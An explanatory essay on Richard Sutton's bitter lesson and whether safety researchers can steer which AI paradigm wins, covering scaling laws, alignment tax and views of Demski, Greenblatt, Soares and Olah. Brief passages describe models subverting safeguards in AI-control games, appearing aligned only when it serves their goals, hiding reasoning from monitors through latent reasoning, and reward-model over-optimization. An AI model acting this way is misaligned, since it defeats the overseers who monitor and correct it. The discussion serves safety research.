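# Does the bitter lesson stop safety researchers from choosing how AI is built?

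## What the bitter lesson claims

The bitter lesson is the claim that, in the history of artificial intelligence, general methods that exploit growing computation outperform methods that build in human knowledge in the long run. The name comes from Richard Sutton's two-page essay *The Bitter Lesson* (2019). Sutton is a founder of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from rewards by trial and error, and won the 2024 Turing Award. The essay has no equations and no data beyond a few historical cases, yet its claim has become a working rule in the industry. In *Animals vs Ghosts* (2025), the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy reports that people who build the leading language models routinely ask whether an idea is "bitter lesson pilled", meaning that it benefits automatically from added computation, to guess whether it is worth pursuing.

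That habit matters especially to alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what their developers intend, because a proposal for a safer kind of AI can fail the test before anyone has built it. Whether it should fail depends a good deal on what Sutton wrote.

### Cheap computation and the four steps

Sutton's explanation starts with the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. This is a generalised form of Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years). Research projects are short by comparison, and researchers mostly plan them as if their computing power will stay fixed. With fixed computing power, one of the few ways to improve a program is to build in human knowledge of the problem. But far more computation becomes available soon after the project ends.

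Sutton draws a four-step pattern from this, citing chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers try to build their knowledge into a system. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. In the long run, the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge even hinders further progress. Finally, a breakthrough comes from an opposing approach that scales up computation through search and learning. The lesson is bitter for the people whose favoured approach lost.

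The argument depends on the third step more than it seems to. Falling prices alone would not produce the pattern, because both programs can run on the new machine. If expert knowledge cut a program's computation by nine-tenths in 1990 and still did so in 2010, that program would still be ahead. For the pattern to appear, the knowledge has to become less useful as machines become more powerful, or keep the program from using them well.

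Sutton expects this because encoding knowledge takes researchers' time away from using computation, and because they become attached to one approach or the other. Hand-built knowledge also tends to complicate a program in ways that make general methods harder to apply. These reasons rest on his broader view that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. Any simple scheme for space, objects or other agents will leave out most of that complexity, so he thinks developers should build in only methods that let a system discover such things for itself.

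Sutton concedes that using knowledge and using computation "need not run counter to each other"; they only tend to in practice. He held to this six years later in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton* (2025). Patel asked why one could not start from a language model, full of human knowledge, and add learning from experience. Sutton answered that such a start never has to be bad, but that it has always turned out badly. He said his explanation, that people get locked in, was speculation. The conflict between knowledge and computation is therefore a pattern in how research has gone, which nobody has derived from the nature of programs, and some cases are mixed. The physicist Michael Nielsen points out in notes on the essay that the chess machine Deep Blue combined massive search with roughly 8,000 features for judging positions, many of them from expert knowledge.

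### Two classes of method

Search means trying many possibilities and comparing the results, as a chess program does when it plays through millions of possible sequences of moves. Learning means adjusting a system using data or experience. Sutton singles out these two methods because they seem to scale without limit. A program with more computation can search further or learn from more data or experience.

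Search and learning are each a broad class of methods. In speech recognition, Sutton credits learning with the success of the statistical models of the 1970s, which beat systems built on human knowledge of words and the vocal tract, and also with that of the deep neural networks that later outdid those models. Someone who had fully absorbed the lesson in 1980 would have known to choose learning but would have had little idea which learning method to choose. Sutton contrasts methods that scale with methods that rely on human knowledge. He does not rank the scalable methods against each other, beyond remarking that the newer speech systems relied on even less human knowledge and used even more computation.

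The lesson also has no timescale. Nielsen objects that the word "ultimately" could mean five years or a hundred, so the lesson leaves open whether knowledge, computation or a mixture is the best bet for the next decade. He treats it as a heuristic to keep in mind while testing things empirically. Sutton has since been at least as modest, telling Patel that the lesson is an empirical observation about one seventy-year period and need not hold for the next seventy years.

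Popular versions of the lesson are stronger than the original. *Smaller, Faster, Cheaper* (2025), a work on efficient model design, traces the slogan "Scale Is All You Need" to the essay, possibly through a misreading, and argues that scaling alone is insufficient. Sutton calls for general methods that can use computation, and somebody has to invent those. People also confuse a developer's knowledge of a domain with a system's focus on it. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that developers will need to know less and less about proteins to build a system that predicts how proteins fold, but that the system will still gain from working only on proteins. A narrow system can therefore be fully consistent with the lesson.

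Researchers have not settled whether large language models, today's dominant AI systems, are an example of the bitter lesson. The models use massive computation, but they also take in an enormous amount of human knowledge from human writing, so Sutton told Patel that whether they qualify is "an interesting question". He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them, and would count that as another instance of the lesson. Karpathy partly agrees. Because people write the text, curate the examples and tune the training tasks, he considers language models at best "practically" bitter lesson pilled, compared with most of what came before. Sutton does use the lesson here to choose between two methods that both scale, but only by arguing that one of them will run out of human data. If neither method has such a limit, that argument can't be used to choose between them.

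Safety does not come up anywhere in the 2019 essay. "Effective" there means effective at the task.

### Terms for comparing ways of building AI

An *AI paradigm* is a broad way of building AI systems, defined by the kind of model, the material it learns from and the task it learns to do. Large language models are one paradigm. Developers take a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters), train it on human text to predict what comes next, and then usually train it further with rewards. AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that learned board games purely by playing against itself, belongs to a different paradigm. Both paradigms use learning methods that can make use of more computation.

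The *architecture* is the layout of the network, which determines how information moves through it. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each word can draw directly on any earlier word in the passage. An LSTM, an older design, processes one word at a time and carries forward a running memory. The *training objective* is the quantity that training is meant to raise or lower. For a language model in its first phase of training, it is the error in predicting the next word; for AlphaZero, it relates to winning the game. Developers can change either the architecture or the objective without changing the other, so "the paradigm" is several choices that they have made together.

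*Inductive bias* means the assumptions built into a method that favour some solutions over others before it is given any data. A convolutional network, long the standard for images, applies the same small filter at every position in a picture. This builds in the assumption that a cat looks the same in the left corner as in the right, and Sutton notes that modern vision systems keep it. Some inductive bias is unavoidable, and it can help a great deal. Nielsen cites the physicist Kyle Cranmer on problems in lattice field theory that are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the right symmetries. The lesson therefore warns against the detailed assumptions that people draw from their own understanding of a subject, not against all assumptions.

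*End-to-end training* means adjusting all parts of a system together to improve one final measure of success. An older speech recogniser might have one component for sounds, another for words and a third for grammar, each tuned separately. An end-to-end recogniser is a single network that turns audio into text, and training adjusts the whole network to reduce errors in that text. Nobody decides what the middle of the network should represent, which helps performance but makes the network harder to inspect.

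A *scaling law* is a fitted curve that relates a model's error to the computation, data or parameters used. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the basic form:

$$L(C) = L_{\infty} + A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

Here $L$ is the loss (the model's error on text it has not seen), $C$ is the computation, $L_{\infty}$ is the floor that the loss cannot go below however much computation is used, and $\alpha$ sets how fast the loss falls toward that floor as computation grows. For language models $\alpha$ tends to be small. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) trained transformers of many sizes and fitted a curve with no floor and an exponent of about 0.05 for computation. On that curve, ten times the computation lowers the loss by about 11%, and halving the loss takes about a million ($2^{20}$) times the computation.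 They saw no sign of the trend flattening, though they noted that it must eventually.

Because the curve is so shallow, small differences in loss correspond to large differences in computation. A method's *compute penalty* is how many times as much computation it needs to match a rival's performance. It is one form of what alignment researchers often call an alignment tax. Kaplan and colleagues found that the proportions of a transformer hardly mattered, and that a network with 6 very wide layers came within 3% of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. But to make up a full 3% on their curve, a developer would need $1.03^{20}$, or about 1.8, times the computation.

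Suppose now that two methods have the same floor and the same exponent and differ only in the constant $A$. Setting their losses equal gives

$$\frac{C_2}{C_1} = \left(\frac{A_2}{A_1}\right)^{1/\alpha}$$

and the scale of the computation has dropped out. The penalty is the same for a small model as for a huge one, and the two methods are *comparably scalable*. If the second method has a smaller exponent, its penalty grows without limit as both scale up. If it has a higher floor, there comes a point beyond which no amount of computation will let it match the first. Those last two cases are what Sutton's third step looks like on a graph. A constant penalty may still be too expensive for anyone to accept, but then the obstacle is cost, and the four-step pattern has nothing to do with it.

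The last term is *alignable*. A system is more alignable if developers can more easily make it do what they intend, and more easily check it. A model that sets out its working in plain words, and does what the words describe, is more alignable than an equally capable one that gives only answers. Proposals for more alignable systems can involve fundamental changes to the paradigm. In *From Model Training to Model Raising*, Aydin, Cyron and colleagues (2025) object that developers now add human values only after a model's core abilities are in place, and want those values to be part of training from the start.

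### Why the paradigm might matter for alignment

One reason is that paradigms differ in how much of a system's reasoning anyone can read. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers have made large gains by letting models use extra computation on intermediate steps before the final answer. When a language model writes those steps out as text (its chain of thought), a person or a monitoring program can check them for signs of trouble. A model could also use the extra computation to reason in internal vectors of numbers (latent reasoning), which would leave no text to check.

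Paradigms also differ in whether they train a system to pursue outcomes. A network that only predicts human text gets no reward for what happens in the world afterwards. One that learns from rewards over long tasks will tend towards whatever earns the reward, including methods its developers never considered. Sutton regards having goals as the essence of intelligence and thinks language models lack them, so the successor he expects would be trained to pursue outcomes. The training data may matter too. *No, alignment isn't solved*, in the news publication Transformer, reports the view that training on vast amounts of human writing gives models a grasp of human values that nobody knew how to teach to earlier kinds of system. *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* applies the lesson more pessimistically, arguing that the fastest path to more powerful AI will probably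 continue to reveal little about how the systems work.

Some alignment researchers infer from the bitter lesson, or from competitive pressure more generally, that nobody can steer AI towards a safer paradigm, so safety work must adapt to whichever paradigm wins. Others reply that it matters which scalable methods people develop first, and that the lesson gives no reason to prefer one method over another when both scale about equally well.

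## The argument that safety researchers must adapt, premise by premise

People who think that safety researchers must adapt to the winning paradigm usually make the case in a sentence or two. Written out, it has four premises:

1. General methods that can use growing computation win in the long run.
2. Competition between developers picks the winning paradigm, whatever anyone would prefer.
3. Safer paradigms are less competitive, because safety features are a form of built-in human design.
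4. The people who put safety first are too few to change this.

The conclusion is that they should take the winning paradigm as given and make it as safe as they can.

Only the premise about computation comes from Sutton. The premise about competition comes from economics, and the one about numbers is a judgement about a small field. The claim that safety features are the kind of human design that loses is an interpretation of Sutton. Someone who thinks safety researchers must adapt could also argue without Sutton, saying only that safer systems will cost more and that developers under competitive pressure won't pay for them.

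The argument also needs a fifth premise, that adapting has a decent chance of working. If nobody can steer AI towards a safer paradigm or make the prevailing one safe, the other four premises are a reason to try to stop AI development instead.

The conclusion also has three versions, which are easy to confuse. In the strong version, only one paradigm can win, and technology and economics have already determined which. In the medium version, only scalable methods can win, but there may be several, so people can still influence which one does. In the weak version, people can influence which paradigm wins, but other safety work is a better use of their effort.

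The medium version follows almost directly from the premise about computation. The weak version is a comparison. Suppose that an extra year of one researcher's work on steering raises the chance that a safer paradigm prevails by $p_s$, and that this outcome would lower the risk of catastrophe by $g_s$. Define $p_a$ and $g_a$ the same way for a technique that makes the prevailing paradigm safer. The weak version is then the claim that

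$$p_s\,g_s < p_a\,g_a$$

In an invented example, a year of steering work raises the chance that steering succeeds by 1 in 10,000, and success would cut the risk by 20 percentage points. A year of adapting work raises its chance of success by 1 in 500, and success would cut the risk by half a point. The year of steering then reduces the risk by twice as much on average, even though it is twenty times less likely to make the difference. So the weak version doesn't follow from the claim that steering will probably fail. Defenders of the weak version also need a view on how much safer AI would be if steering succeeded, and the bitter lesson has no bearing on that.

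One argument for working on today's systems doesn't depend on any of the four premises. Researchers can run experiments on systems that exist, and a successor will probably reuse many of the same techniques, so some of what they learn should carry over. That is a good reason for many people to adapt, but it doesn't support the claim that steering is hopeless.

### How many paradigms can win

The premise about computation holds only while computing power keeps growing and methods keep turning it into better results. Econlib's *learning the bitter lesson in 2026* (2026) points out that either could be near a limit. A physical limit on computing power would undercut Sutton's explanation, because researchers with fixed computing power would be right to build their own knowledge into their systems.

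A shortage of data would have a narrower effect, because it would hurt methods that learn from human writing but not other scalable methods. CeSIA's *Scaling*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, cites an estimate that developers will exhaust high-quality public text between 2026 and 2032. The chapter also cites a 2024 estimate that about 65% of the gains in language models came from more computation and data and about 35% from better algorithms. On those figures, scale matters more, as the premise requires, but people still had to invent the algorithms behind about a third of the progress.

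Even if scalable methods always win, the strong version of the argument requires that only one paradigm could win. How plausible that is depends on how finely one divides paradigms. *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, treats AI systems as a family tree and asks how far back a new paradigm would branch off. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities) will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning too. Sceptics such as Yann LeCun and Gary Marcus usually think the field went wrong much later, at transformers and language models.

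So the strong version is fairly believable about neural networks but much less so about finer choices, which include many of the differences that matter for safety. Two deep-learning systems of the same size can differ in whether they write out their reasoning and whether their training rewards them for outcomes in the world. Someone could therefore be certain that AGI will be a neural network without knowing whether anyone will be able to read its reasoning.

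### Demski and Greenblatt on having an alternative ready

In 2025 Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, put a safer AI technology at the top of a list of priorities. He argued that when a company's models show signs of misalignment, taking those signs seriously is extremely hard if the company has nothing else to build. A tested alternative would make it easier, because the company could switch to it.

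Demski's alternatives range from small changes in today's generative models to entirely new theory. Infra-Bayesianism falls between these. It is an existing mathematical theory of how to learn and make decisions when none of one's hypotheses fully describes the world, and nobody has implemented it at scale. Demski's test for progress is to build a system that does better on several of the measures used in published demonstrations of unsafe behaviour, without gaming those measures.

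Demski would also make AI less like an agent. Developers would avoid training directly on rewards across long chains of actions, and would stop presenting the system as a separate character. He compares a robot arm that spoon-feeds a disabled person from across the table with the same arm worn as a prosthesis, which lets the person feed themselves. He wants AI that works like the prosthesis, a "super-autocomplete" that gets his own thoughts onto the page.

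Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, thought it would be really hard to make a quite different, safer paradigm "competitive enough", and he had other hopes that looked more achievable. But he stops well short of the strong version of the argument, because he thinks the paradigm may change a good deal and does not assume powerful AI will come from the simplest extension of current methods.

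Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, another alignment researcher, agreed and described a general pattern he distrusts. When a technology is harmful but very competitive, people could reduce the harm directly, add safeguards, or regulate. Instead they set out to develop a fundamentally different technology that does the same job without the harm but is slightly less competitive. He thinks this overstates how much influence anyone has, and that people favour it partly because it sounds good. He allows that safer technologies sometimes replace harmful ones, as plastic billiard balls replaced ivory, but he credits the lower price of plastic. When others objected that governments impose costly safety rules all the time, he said he meant only the deliberate development of a rival built on different principles. Much of the argument was then about solar power. One participant settled on the weak version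 of the claim, that a rival technology can succeed but the same effort does more good elsewhere.

Demski and Greenblatt are partly talking about different thresholds. Greenblatt's "competitive enough" suggests a technology that can withstand market competition. Demski's alternative has to be good enough for a company that has just been frightened by its own model, which is a lower threshold. How much lower depends on whether competitors have seen the same warning and are switching too. If they are, the company can accept quite a large disadvantage, but if it would be switching alone, Greenblatt's doubt applies almost fully.

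Time is also a difficulty. Even a good idea is a long way from the theory and software needed to replace transformers at the largest scale, and participants in the discussion doubted that people could close that gap in two years without help from AI. One of them saw this as a reason to continue, because once AI systems can do research, people can set them to work on even a very incomplete research agenda. That weakens the premise about numbers, since a small group could then start work it has no hope of finishing alone. But the same AI systems will be at least as available to people improving the prevailing paradigm.

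The premise about competition could also be wrong because the leading companies may have some choice. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, calls the progress of AI "inexorable" but thinks people can change "the order in which things are built". He compares it to a bus that nobody can stop but people can steer. Because he runs one of the competitors, he knows how much choice such a company has, but he also has an obvious interest in believing that it can compete and still influence how AI develops.

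### Whether safety features are the kind of design that loses

Sutton's lesson counts against safer paradigms only if safety features resemble the expert knowledge built into the losing approaches to chess and speech recognition. CeSIA gives the transformer as an example of human design that doesn't resemble such knowledge. Its designers engineered it very deliberately but built no particular facts about language into it.

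Some safety features pass this test. A rule that a model's reasoning must go through readable text restricts how information moves without building in a way to solve any problem. The rule may well make the model less efficient, because text could be a slow channel, but that is an ordinary drawback that researchers can measure. A design that makes a model represent the world in concepts chosen by people, however, is close to what Sutton had in mind, and his view that the contents of minds are endlessly complex implies that such a design will fall behind. The reason given in the premise therefore applies to only some safety features.

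*The case for a negative alignment tax* (2024) denies the premise. An alignment tax is the extra cost of making a system aligned, and the post argues that this cost can be negative, meaning that safety properties make a system more capable. Its main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. This made models less toxic and much more useful, so all the leading companies adopted it, including some that seemed to care little about alignment. The post quotes a 2022 Anthropic finding that models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters lost capability from such training, while large models gained. If results like that were common, competition would push developers towards safety.

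Readers of the post raised two good objections. One was that the raters had rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together, and the model would probably have been even more capable if they had rewarded helpfulness alone.

The other objection was that "alignment tax" has several meanings. It can mean how much safety work reduces AI's usefulness on average. It can also mean how much harder it is to build the nearest safe transformative AI than the nearest dangerous one, or the same comparison using expected difficulties instead of the nearest cases. Human feedback may have made AI more useful on average without narrowing the gap between the nearest cases. The authors accepted the distinction.

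Whether safety researchers can steer how AI is built depends on the gap. Human feedback is weak evidence about that gap, because developers added it to language models without changing the paradigm. It is the best example of safety work whose benefits justified the effort, and it succeeded by adapting to the existing paradigm.

### Soares and Olah on understanding

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the clearest example of someone who reasons from the bitter lesson without concluding that safety researchers must adapt. He infers that developers who take the fastest path to more powerful AI will probably continue to learn little about how the systems work. This goes further than Sutton, who advises developers not to build their understanding of a subject into a system. Developers might still come to understand the system by examining it afterwards, and Soares acknowledges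 that the lesson does not rule this out.

In *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies*, however, he predicts that a close look inside today's models would reveal a mess, and that whoever untangled it well enough to point the AI at a goal would also learn how to make it more powerful. He thinks the gains in power would come before the ability to point it at a goal. Regulators would be unable to tell real solutions from fake ones, and any theory of how an AI thinks would face its real test only when the AI was powerful enough to do irreversible harm.

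So Soares recommends that the world "stop entirely" and look for another way forward, such as uploading human minds to computers. His fallback is to "make AI a science again". That is a form of steering, but he thinks it works only if something prevents the new science from causing a catastrophe along the way. He rejects the unstated assumption behind the argument for adapting, which is that adapting can succeed. One reader countered with the Wright brothers, who improved their gliders and solved the problem of control once the gliders were good enough. The comparison is partly fair, but the brothers could build another glider after a crash, and Soares's argument is about cases where nobody gets a second attempt.

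Chris Olah had a more hopeful view of the same problem in 2019, when he led a team at OpenAI studying the insides of neural networks. Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, described it in *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* (2019), cautioning that this was his own interpretation. Olah wanted to replace trial and error with "deliberate design". Researchers would use interpretability tools to find out why a model works, use that knowledge to improve it, and in the process learn how it might fail. He hoped this would also change what people regard as normal. Someone who has only ever seen bridges made by piling up wood may not realise what there is to worry about in a bigger bridge, but after seeing one properly analysed, they would notice when the analysis was missing.

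Olah's answer to the premise about numbers was to change what a large field rewards. Machine learning gave academic credit mainly for beating the best score on a benchmark. Olah founded a journal, *Distill*, that gave credit for explaining models, and he hoped to recruit neuroscientists and systems biologists, who already knew how to study complicated things that nobody had designed. He also thought the work would attract researchers without access to large amounts of computation.

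Olah's most radical idea was "microscope AI". Developers would train a model only to predict data, and people would look inside it to see what it had learned and decide what to do. No AI would act in the world. Olah thought such systems were unlikely to compete with agents, but they might last for a while if the largest coalition of AI developers had a strong lead.

The main question for deliberate design was whether it could beat automated methods such as neural architecture search, in which a computer tries many network layouts and keeps the best. If the bitter lesson applies to how people design networks, as well as to what they put in them, it predicts that search will beat human understanding, and so Olah's side will lose.

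In a discussion of Hubinger's account, Olah called the existing approach a formidable competitor and saw "a big gap in effectiveness". His example was InceptionV1, an image-recognition network in which his team had found a cluster of neurons that detect three-dimensional curvature. This suggested that adding neurons there would help the network understand curvature better. Meanwhile, somebody else had simply added a lot of layers, tried a dozen other changes, and got much better results.

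Hubinger gave a reason to persist that doesn't require anyone to sacrifice performance. He wrote that there are many possible roads to AGI, some shorter and some more alignable, and that transparency research opens up more of the alignable ones. Developers may still take the fastest road without considering safety, but if research has made the fastest road a safer one, "that's a win". He accepts that competition determines which road developers take, and tries to change which roads are available. Gietelink Oldenziel could hardly object to this in principle, because the plastic billiard ball succeeded in the same way.

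The difficulty is that such an approach must actually be faster. Olah had asked researchers at leading groups what would make them care about interpretability, and nearly all said they wanted it to show them how to improve their models. He concluded that interpretability would grow quickly once it could do that, but would then also speed up AI. Another participant worried that people who work by trial and error would use the new understanding to narrow their search, and then produce stronger models that once again nobody understood.

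Soares and Olah agree that understanding AI tends to make it both safer and more powerful. They disagree about which effect is larger and which comes first, and neither had much evidence. Alignment researchers in general seem closer to Olah. In a survey reported in *The case for a negative alignment tax*, about 65% of more than a hundred grant-funded alignment researchers disagreed that advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive. But the survey only measures opinion, and Soares could agree with the majority and still expect AI to become more powerful before it becomes safer.

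### The two replies in logical form

Soares cites Sutton's bitter lesson. Greenblatt and Gietelink Oldenziel argue from competitiveness alone, and Olah's admission about the gap in effectiveness doesn't rely on the lesson either. Even proof that the lesson permits safer paradigms would not resolve Greenblatt's doubt, because he never relied on it.

One reply to the argument for adapting is about the order of development:

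- At any given time, developers could pursue several scalable methods.
- How competitive a method is depends partly on how much work people have already put into it.
- People can choose to put early work into a safer method.
- Therefore, which paradigm wins depends partly on what people prefer.

One can reject the premise about competition and still accept that developers adopt whatever performs best when they choose. The objection is only that the best performer was not fixed in advance. The research organisation Ought has argued along these lines, describing rival ways of training AI as competing attractors.

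The other reply is about what the bitter lesson covers:

- The lesson ranks methods that exploit growing computation above methods that rely on built-in human knowledge.
- Some safer methods exploit growing computation about as well as their less safe rivals do.
- Therefore, the lesson gives no reason to expect those safer methods to lose.

This contradicts the reason given in the premise about safer paradigms, that safety features are a form of built-in human design. Safer paradigms might still be less competitive, because even a constant compute penalty can be too expensive.

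The reply about order depends on the reply about coverage. A head start can be enough if the safer method's penalty is constant, but if the penalty grows with scale, a head start only delays the point at which the rival overtakes it. Suppose a safer method always needs three times as much computation as its rival, and early research makes it four times as efficient while the rival doesn't improve. The safer method is then ahead at every scale. But rivals rarely stop improving, and Greenblatt doubts that a small group can produce an advantage that large.

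Neither reply refutes the weak version, which allows that steering can work. The EA Forum's reference entry *alignment tax* reports the alignment researcher Paul Christiano's distinction between paying the tax, by persuading developers or helping them coordinate, and reducing it. People can reduce it by advancing algorithms that are already alignable, which is steering, or by making existing algorithms more alignable, which is adapting. Both compete for the same researchers' time, so choosing between them would require knowing how much each lowers the tax.

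### A different moral: safety methods that scale

*The Sweet Lesson* (2025) takes a different moral from Sutton. It makes no prediction about which paradigm will win. *The Sweet Lesson* proposes that safety methods should themselves get better as they are given more computation. Its examples include:

- deliberative alignment, in which a model reasons about written safety rules before answering, so that more reasoning should produce safer answers;
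- debate, in which AI assistants argue with each other, and a longer and deeper debate should give more confidence that the training rewards honesty;
- AI control, in which a red team and a blue team play out attempts by a model to subvert its safeguards, and a longer game gives a better estimate of how often such attempts would succeed;
- Scientist AI, Yoshua Bengio's proposal for a system that estimates the probability that an action will cause a catastrophe, and whose estimates should become more accurate with more computation.

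A method must improve with computation and also be heading towards something safe. If unlimited debate would favour the more persuasive assistant over the more honest one, extra computation makes matters worse. The post therefore proposes that theorists work out what each method would do with unlimited resources, and that experimenters check whether the theory's assumptions hold in practice. For debate, a theorist would ask whether honesty is the winning strategy in the ideal game, and an experimenter would ask whether training has converged on that strategy.

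Training on human feedback shows why one also has to specify where the computation goes. Companies usually train a separate reward model to predict people's ratings, then train the main model to get high predicted ratings. As one reader of the post pointed out, if this second stage goes on long enough, the predicted ratings keep rising while the answers start to get worse. More computation in that stage therefore eventually does harm, though using more for a larger reward model reduces the problem.

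The post accepts the premise about computation but weakens the premise that safety features are human designs built into the system. A safeguard that works by search or learning is a general method in Sutton's sense, so it should also improve as computation grows. Both camps can use this point, whether they adapt to language models as they are, as with deliberative alignment and AI control, or propose a different kind of system, such as Scientist AI.

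The safeguard must still keep up with the system it guards, which also improves with computation. Bengio believes Scientist AI will keep up, at a cost that compares well with that of running the agent it monitors. In *High-Compute Alignment & Control*, Brown (2025) presented a colleague's argument that simpler models will not be adequate monitors, because an advanced model could appear aligned only when doing so serves its goals.

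## What the history of AI supports

The premise that general methods win in the long run rests mostly on four historical cases: chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. In all four, the approaches that built in the most human knowledge lost. The cases differ a good deal in how long that took and how much human design the winning methods kept.

### The four cases

People had been writing chess programs since about 1950, and most specialists tried to capture how good players understand the game. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue, which relied on massive, deep search, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Sutton recalls that the specialists were not good losers and said that "brute force" was not a general strategy and was not how people play. They were partly right about generality. Search is a general method, but Deep Blue ran on special chess hardware and judged positions partly by features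 that experts had supplied, and learning played little part. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, had no neural network until 2020, when its developers added a small one that had learned to judge positions and kept the search.

Go followed chess about twenty years later. Researchers first put enormous effort into avoiding search by using human knowledge or special features of the game, and almost none of that work mattered in the end. DeepMind's AlphaGo, which beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined search with learning and started from records of human games. Its successor AlphaZero was trained without human games and became stronger. DeepMind also changed the design of the network between the two programs, so game-playing AI is not quite the clean natural experiment that Econlib calls it. People still gave AlphaZero the rules and chose its search procedure. Sutton did not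 think the result was inevitable. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he said that it made him feel vindicated but "could have gone either way", because prior knowledge can help.

In the 1970s DARPA, the US military's research agency, sponsored a speech recognition competition. Some entrants built in knowledge of words, of phonemes (the distinct sounds of a language) and of the vocal tract. Others used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of unseen states and estimate from recordings how likely each state is to produce each sound. The statistical models won, and over the following decades statistical methods came to dominate language processing. Rogers (2026), in slides for the machine learning conference ICLR, recalls an old quip that a speech recogniser gets better every time somebody fires a linguist. Yet the winning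 recognisers still used pronunciation dictionaries written by people, and more than thirty years passed before deep neural networks displaced those recognisers. The same pattern appeared in machine translation. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) reports that some researchers tried to improve statistical translation by modelling syntax and meaning explicitly, until neural translation made their work obsolete.

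Early vision researchers wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes. Later researchers designed features such as SIFT, which describes small patches of an image so that a program can recognise them at another size or angle. Researchers were still publishing influential features of this kind in 2005. Then in 2012 AlexNet, a convolutional network, won the ImageNet contest for labelling photographs. *Learning the Bitter Lesson* (Yousefi and Collins, 2024) reports that AlexNet's five best guesses missed the right label for only 15.3% of the images, an error rate more than 10 percentage points below that of earlier models. The shift away from hand-designed features then took only a few years. But in addition to computation, AlexNet needed a huge collection of photographs that people had labelled, chips that suited it, and convolution, which is itself a human assumption about images.

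### Brooks on where the ingenuity went

Six days after Sutton's essay appeared, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* (2019) that successful AI had always required a lot of human ingenuity, and that people had only changed where they applied it. His main example was convolution. Without it, a network would have to learn from data that an object can appear anywhere in the picture, and he thought this would make learning take many orders of magnitude more resources. For most problems, people also have to design the network and the training procedure.

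Developers can also put human knowledge into training data. Brooks describes a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with some tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. No person would do that, because stop signs are red and speed limit signs are white. The network lacked colour constancy, the ability to recognise a surface's colour under different lighting. Developers could correct this with far more images and better labels, but Brooks calls that switch "sleight of hand", because he thinks it builds in human knowledge just as much as programming colour constancy directly would.

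Brooks and Sutton mostly describe the same facts about network design. Sutton writes in his essay that modern vision systems keep convolution, and he has since told Sequoia Capital that AI does need "fancy algorithms", provided they scale with computation. Brooks therefore refutes the popular idea that computation alone is enough, and narrows Sutton's claim to a claim about which kinds of human design last.

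A reader of Brooks's post suggested judging built-in knowledge by whether it rules out wrong answers without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this fairly well, since a cat is a cat wherever it appears in the picture. A hand-written rule that cats have pointed ears does not, because some cats have folded ears. The ear rule may still help a weak program that would make worse mistakes without it, but as the rest of the program improves, the rule causes a growing share of the remaining errors. This is one way built-in knowledge can help in the short run and hold a system back later, as in the third step of Sutton's pattern.

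The objection about data is harder to answer. AlexNet learned from photographs, each labelled with a person's judgement of what it showed. If those labels count as human knowledge, AlexNet depended on a great deal of it, even though it is the most famous case of learning outperforming hand-built knowledge.

Brooks also attacked Sutton's explanation. He reported that, according to some computer architects, the doubling time for computing power on a single chip was going from one year to twenty. The computers in a self-driving car used about 2,500 watts, compared with 20 for a human brain, and only very large companies could afford to train many of the networks. He considered this unsustainable. He was right that universities would struggle to keep up, but developers have continued to scale up, partly by spending far more money, in an effort that Econlib compares to the Manhattan Project. However,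 Sutton's explanation relies on computation becoming cheaper, and growth from bigger budgets lasts only as long as investors are willing to pay. Sutton seems to take the energy problem seriously too, since his new company, Oak Lab, is aiming for a trillion-parameter system that runs on 20 watts.

Brooks's point about design matters for steering how AI is built, because people choose the network, data and training procedure of whichever method wins. They could make some of those choices with safety in mind. The historical cases give them reason to avoid choices that stop a system from making good use of more computation.

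### Twenty years of vision papers

Yousefi and Collins tried to measure whether a whole field had moved in the direction Sutton describes. They sampled about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models (two versions of GPT-4o, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) read each title and abstract and gave scores from 0 to 10 for how far the work favoured:

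- learning from data over human engineering;
- search over hand-made rules of thumb;
- methods that improve with more computation;
- general methods over specific ones;
- basic principles of computation over imitating the brain.

The scores for learning and for scaling with computation rose over the two decades, most sharply between 2015 and 2020. The score for search did not rise, although search is one of the two methods Sutton recommends. The search result is hard to interpret because the instructions to the models listed gradient descent, which is used to train nearly all neural networks, as an example of search. A paper about learning could therefore score high for search as well.

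Yousefi and Collins then compared the scores with citations, using a logarithmic scale because a few papers receive a huge number. In each year up to 2014, a paper's total score explained at most 5% of the variation in citations. In 2015 it explained 17%. In 2017 each extra point, out of a possible 50, was associated with about 20% more citations. They conclude that following the lesson became a better predictor of influence over time, but their yearly figures look more like a temporary rise, since the total score explained almost nothing in 2021 and about 9% in 2024.

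The researchers acknowledge that no human experts checked the scores, that abstracts leave out much of a paper, and that they studied a single conference. The three models that scored the abstracts agreed moderately well on most of the questions but hardly at all on basic principles. The models had also learned from text written after deep learning had won, so they may have recognised famous papers, or known which methods turned out well, and scored accordingly. Citations reflect what other researchers took up, so a fashion for deep learning would have raised them whether or not the methods were better. The study is decent evidence that vision researchers moved towards learning and scale, but it can't show why.

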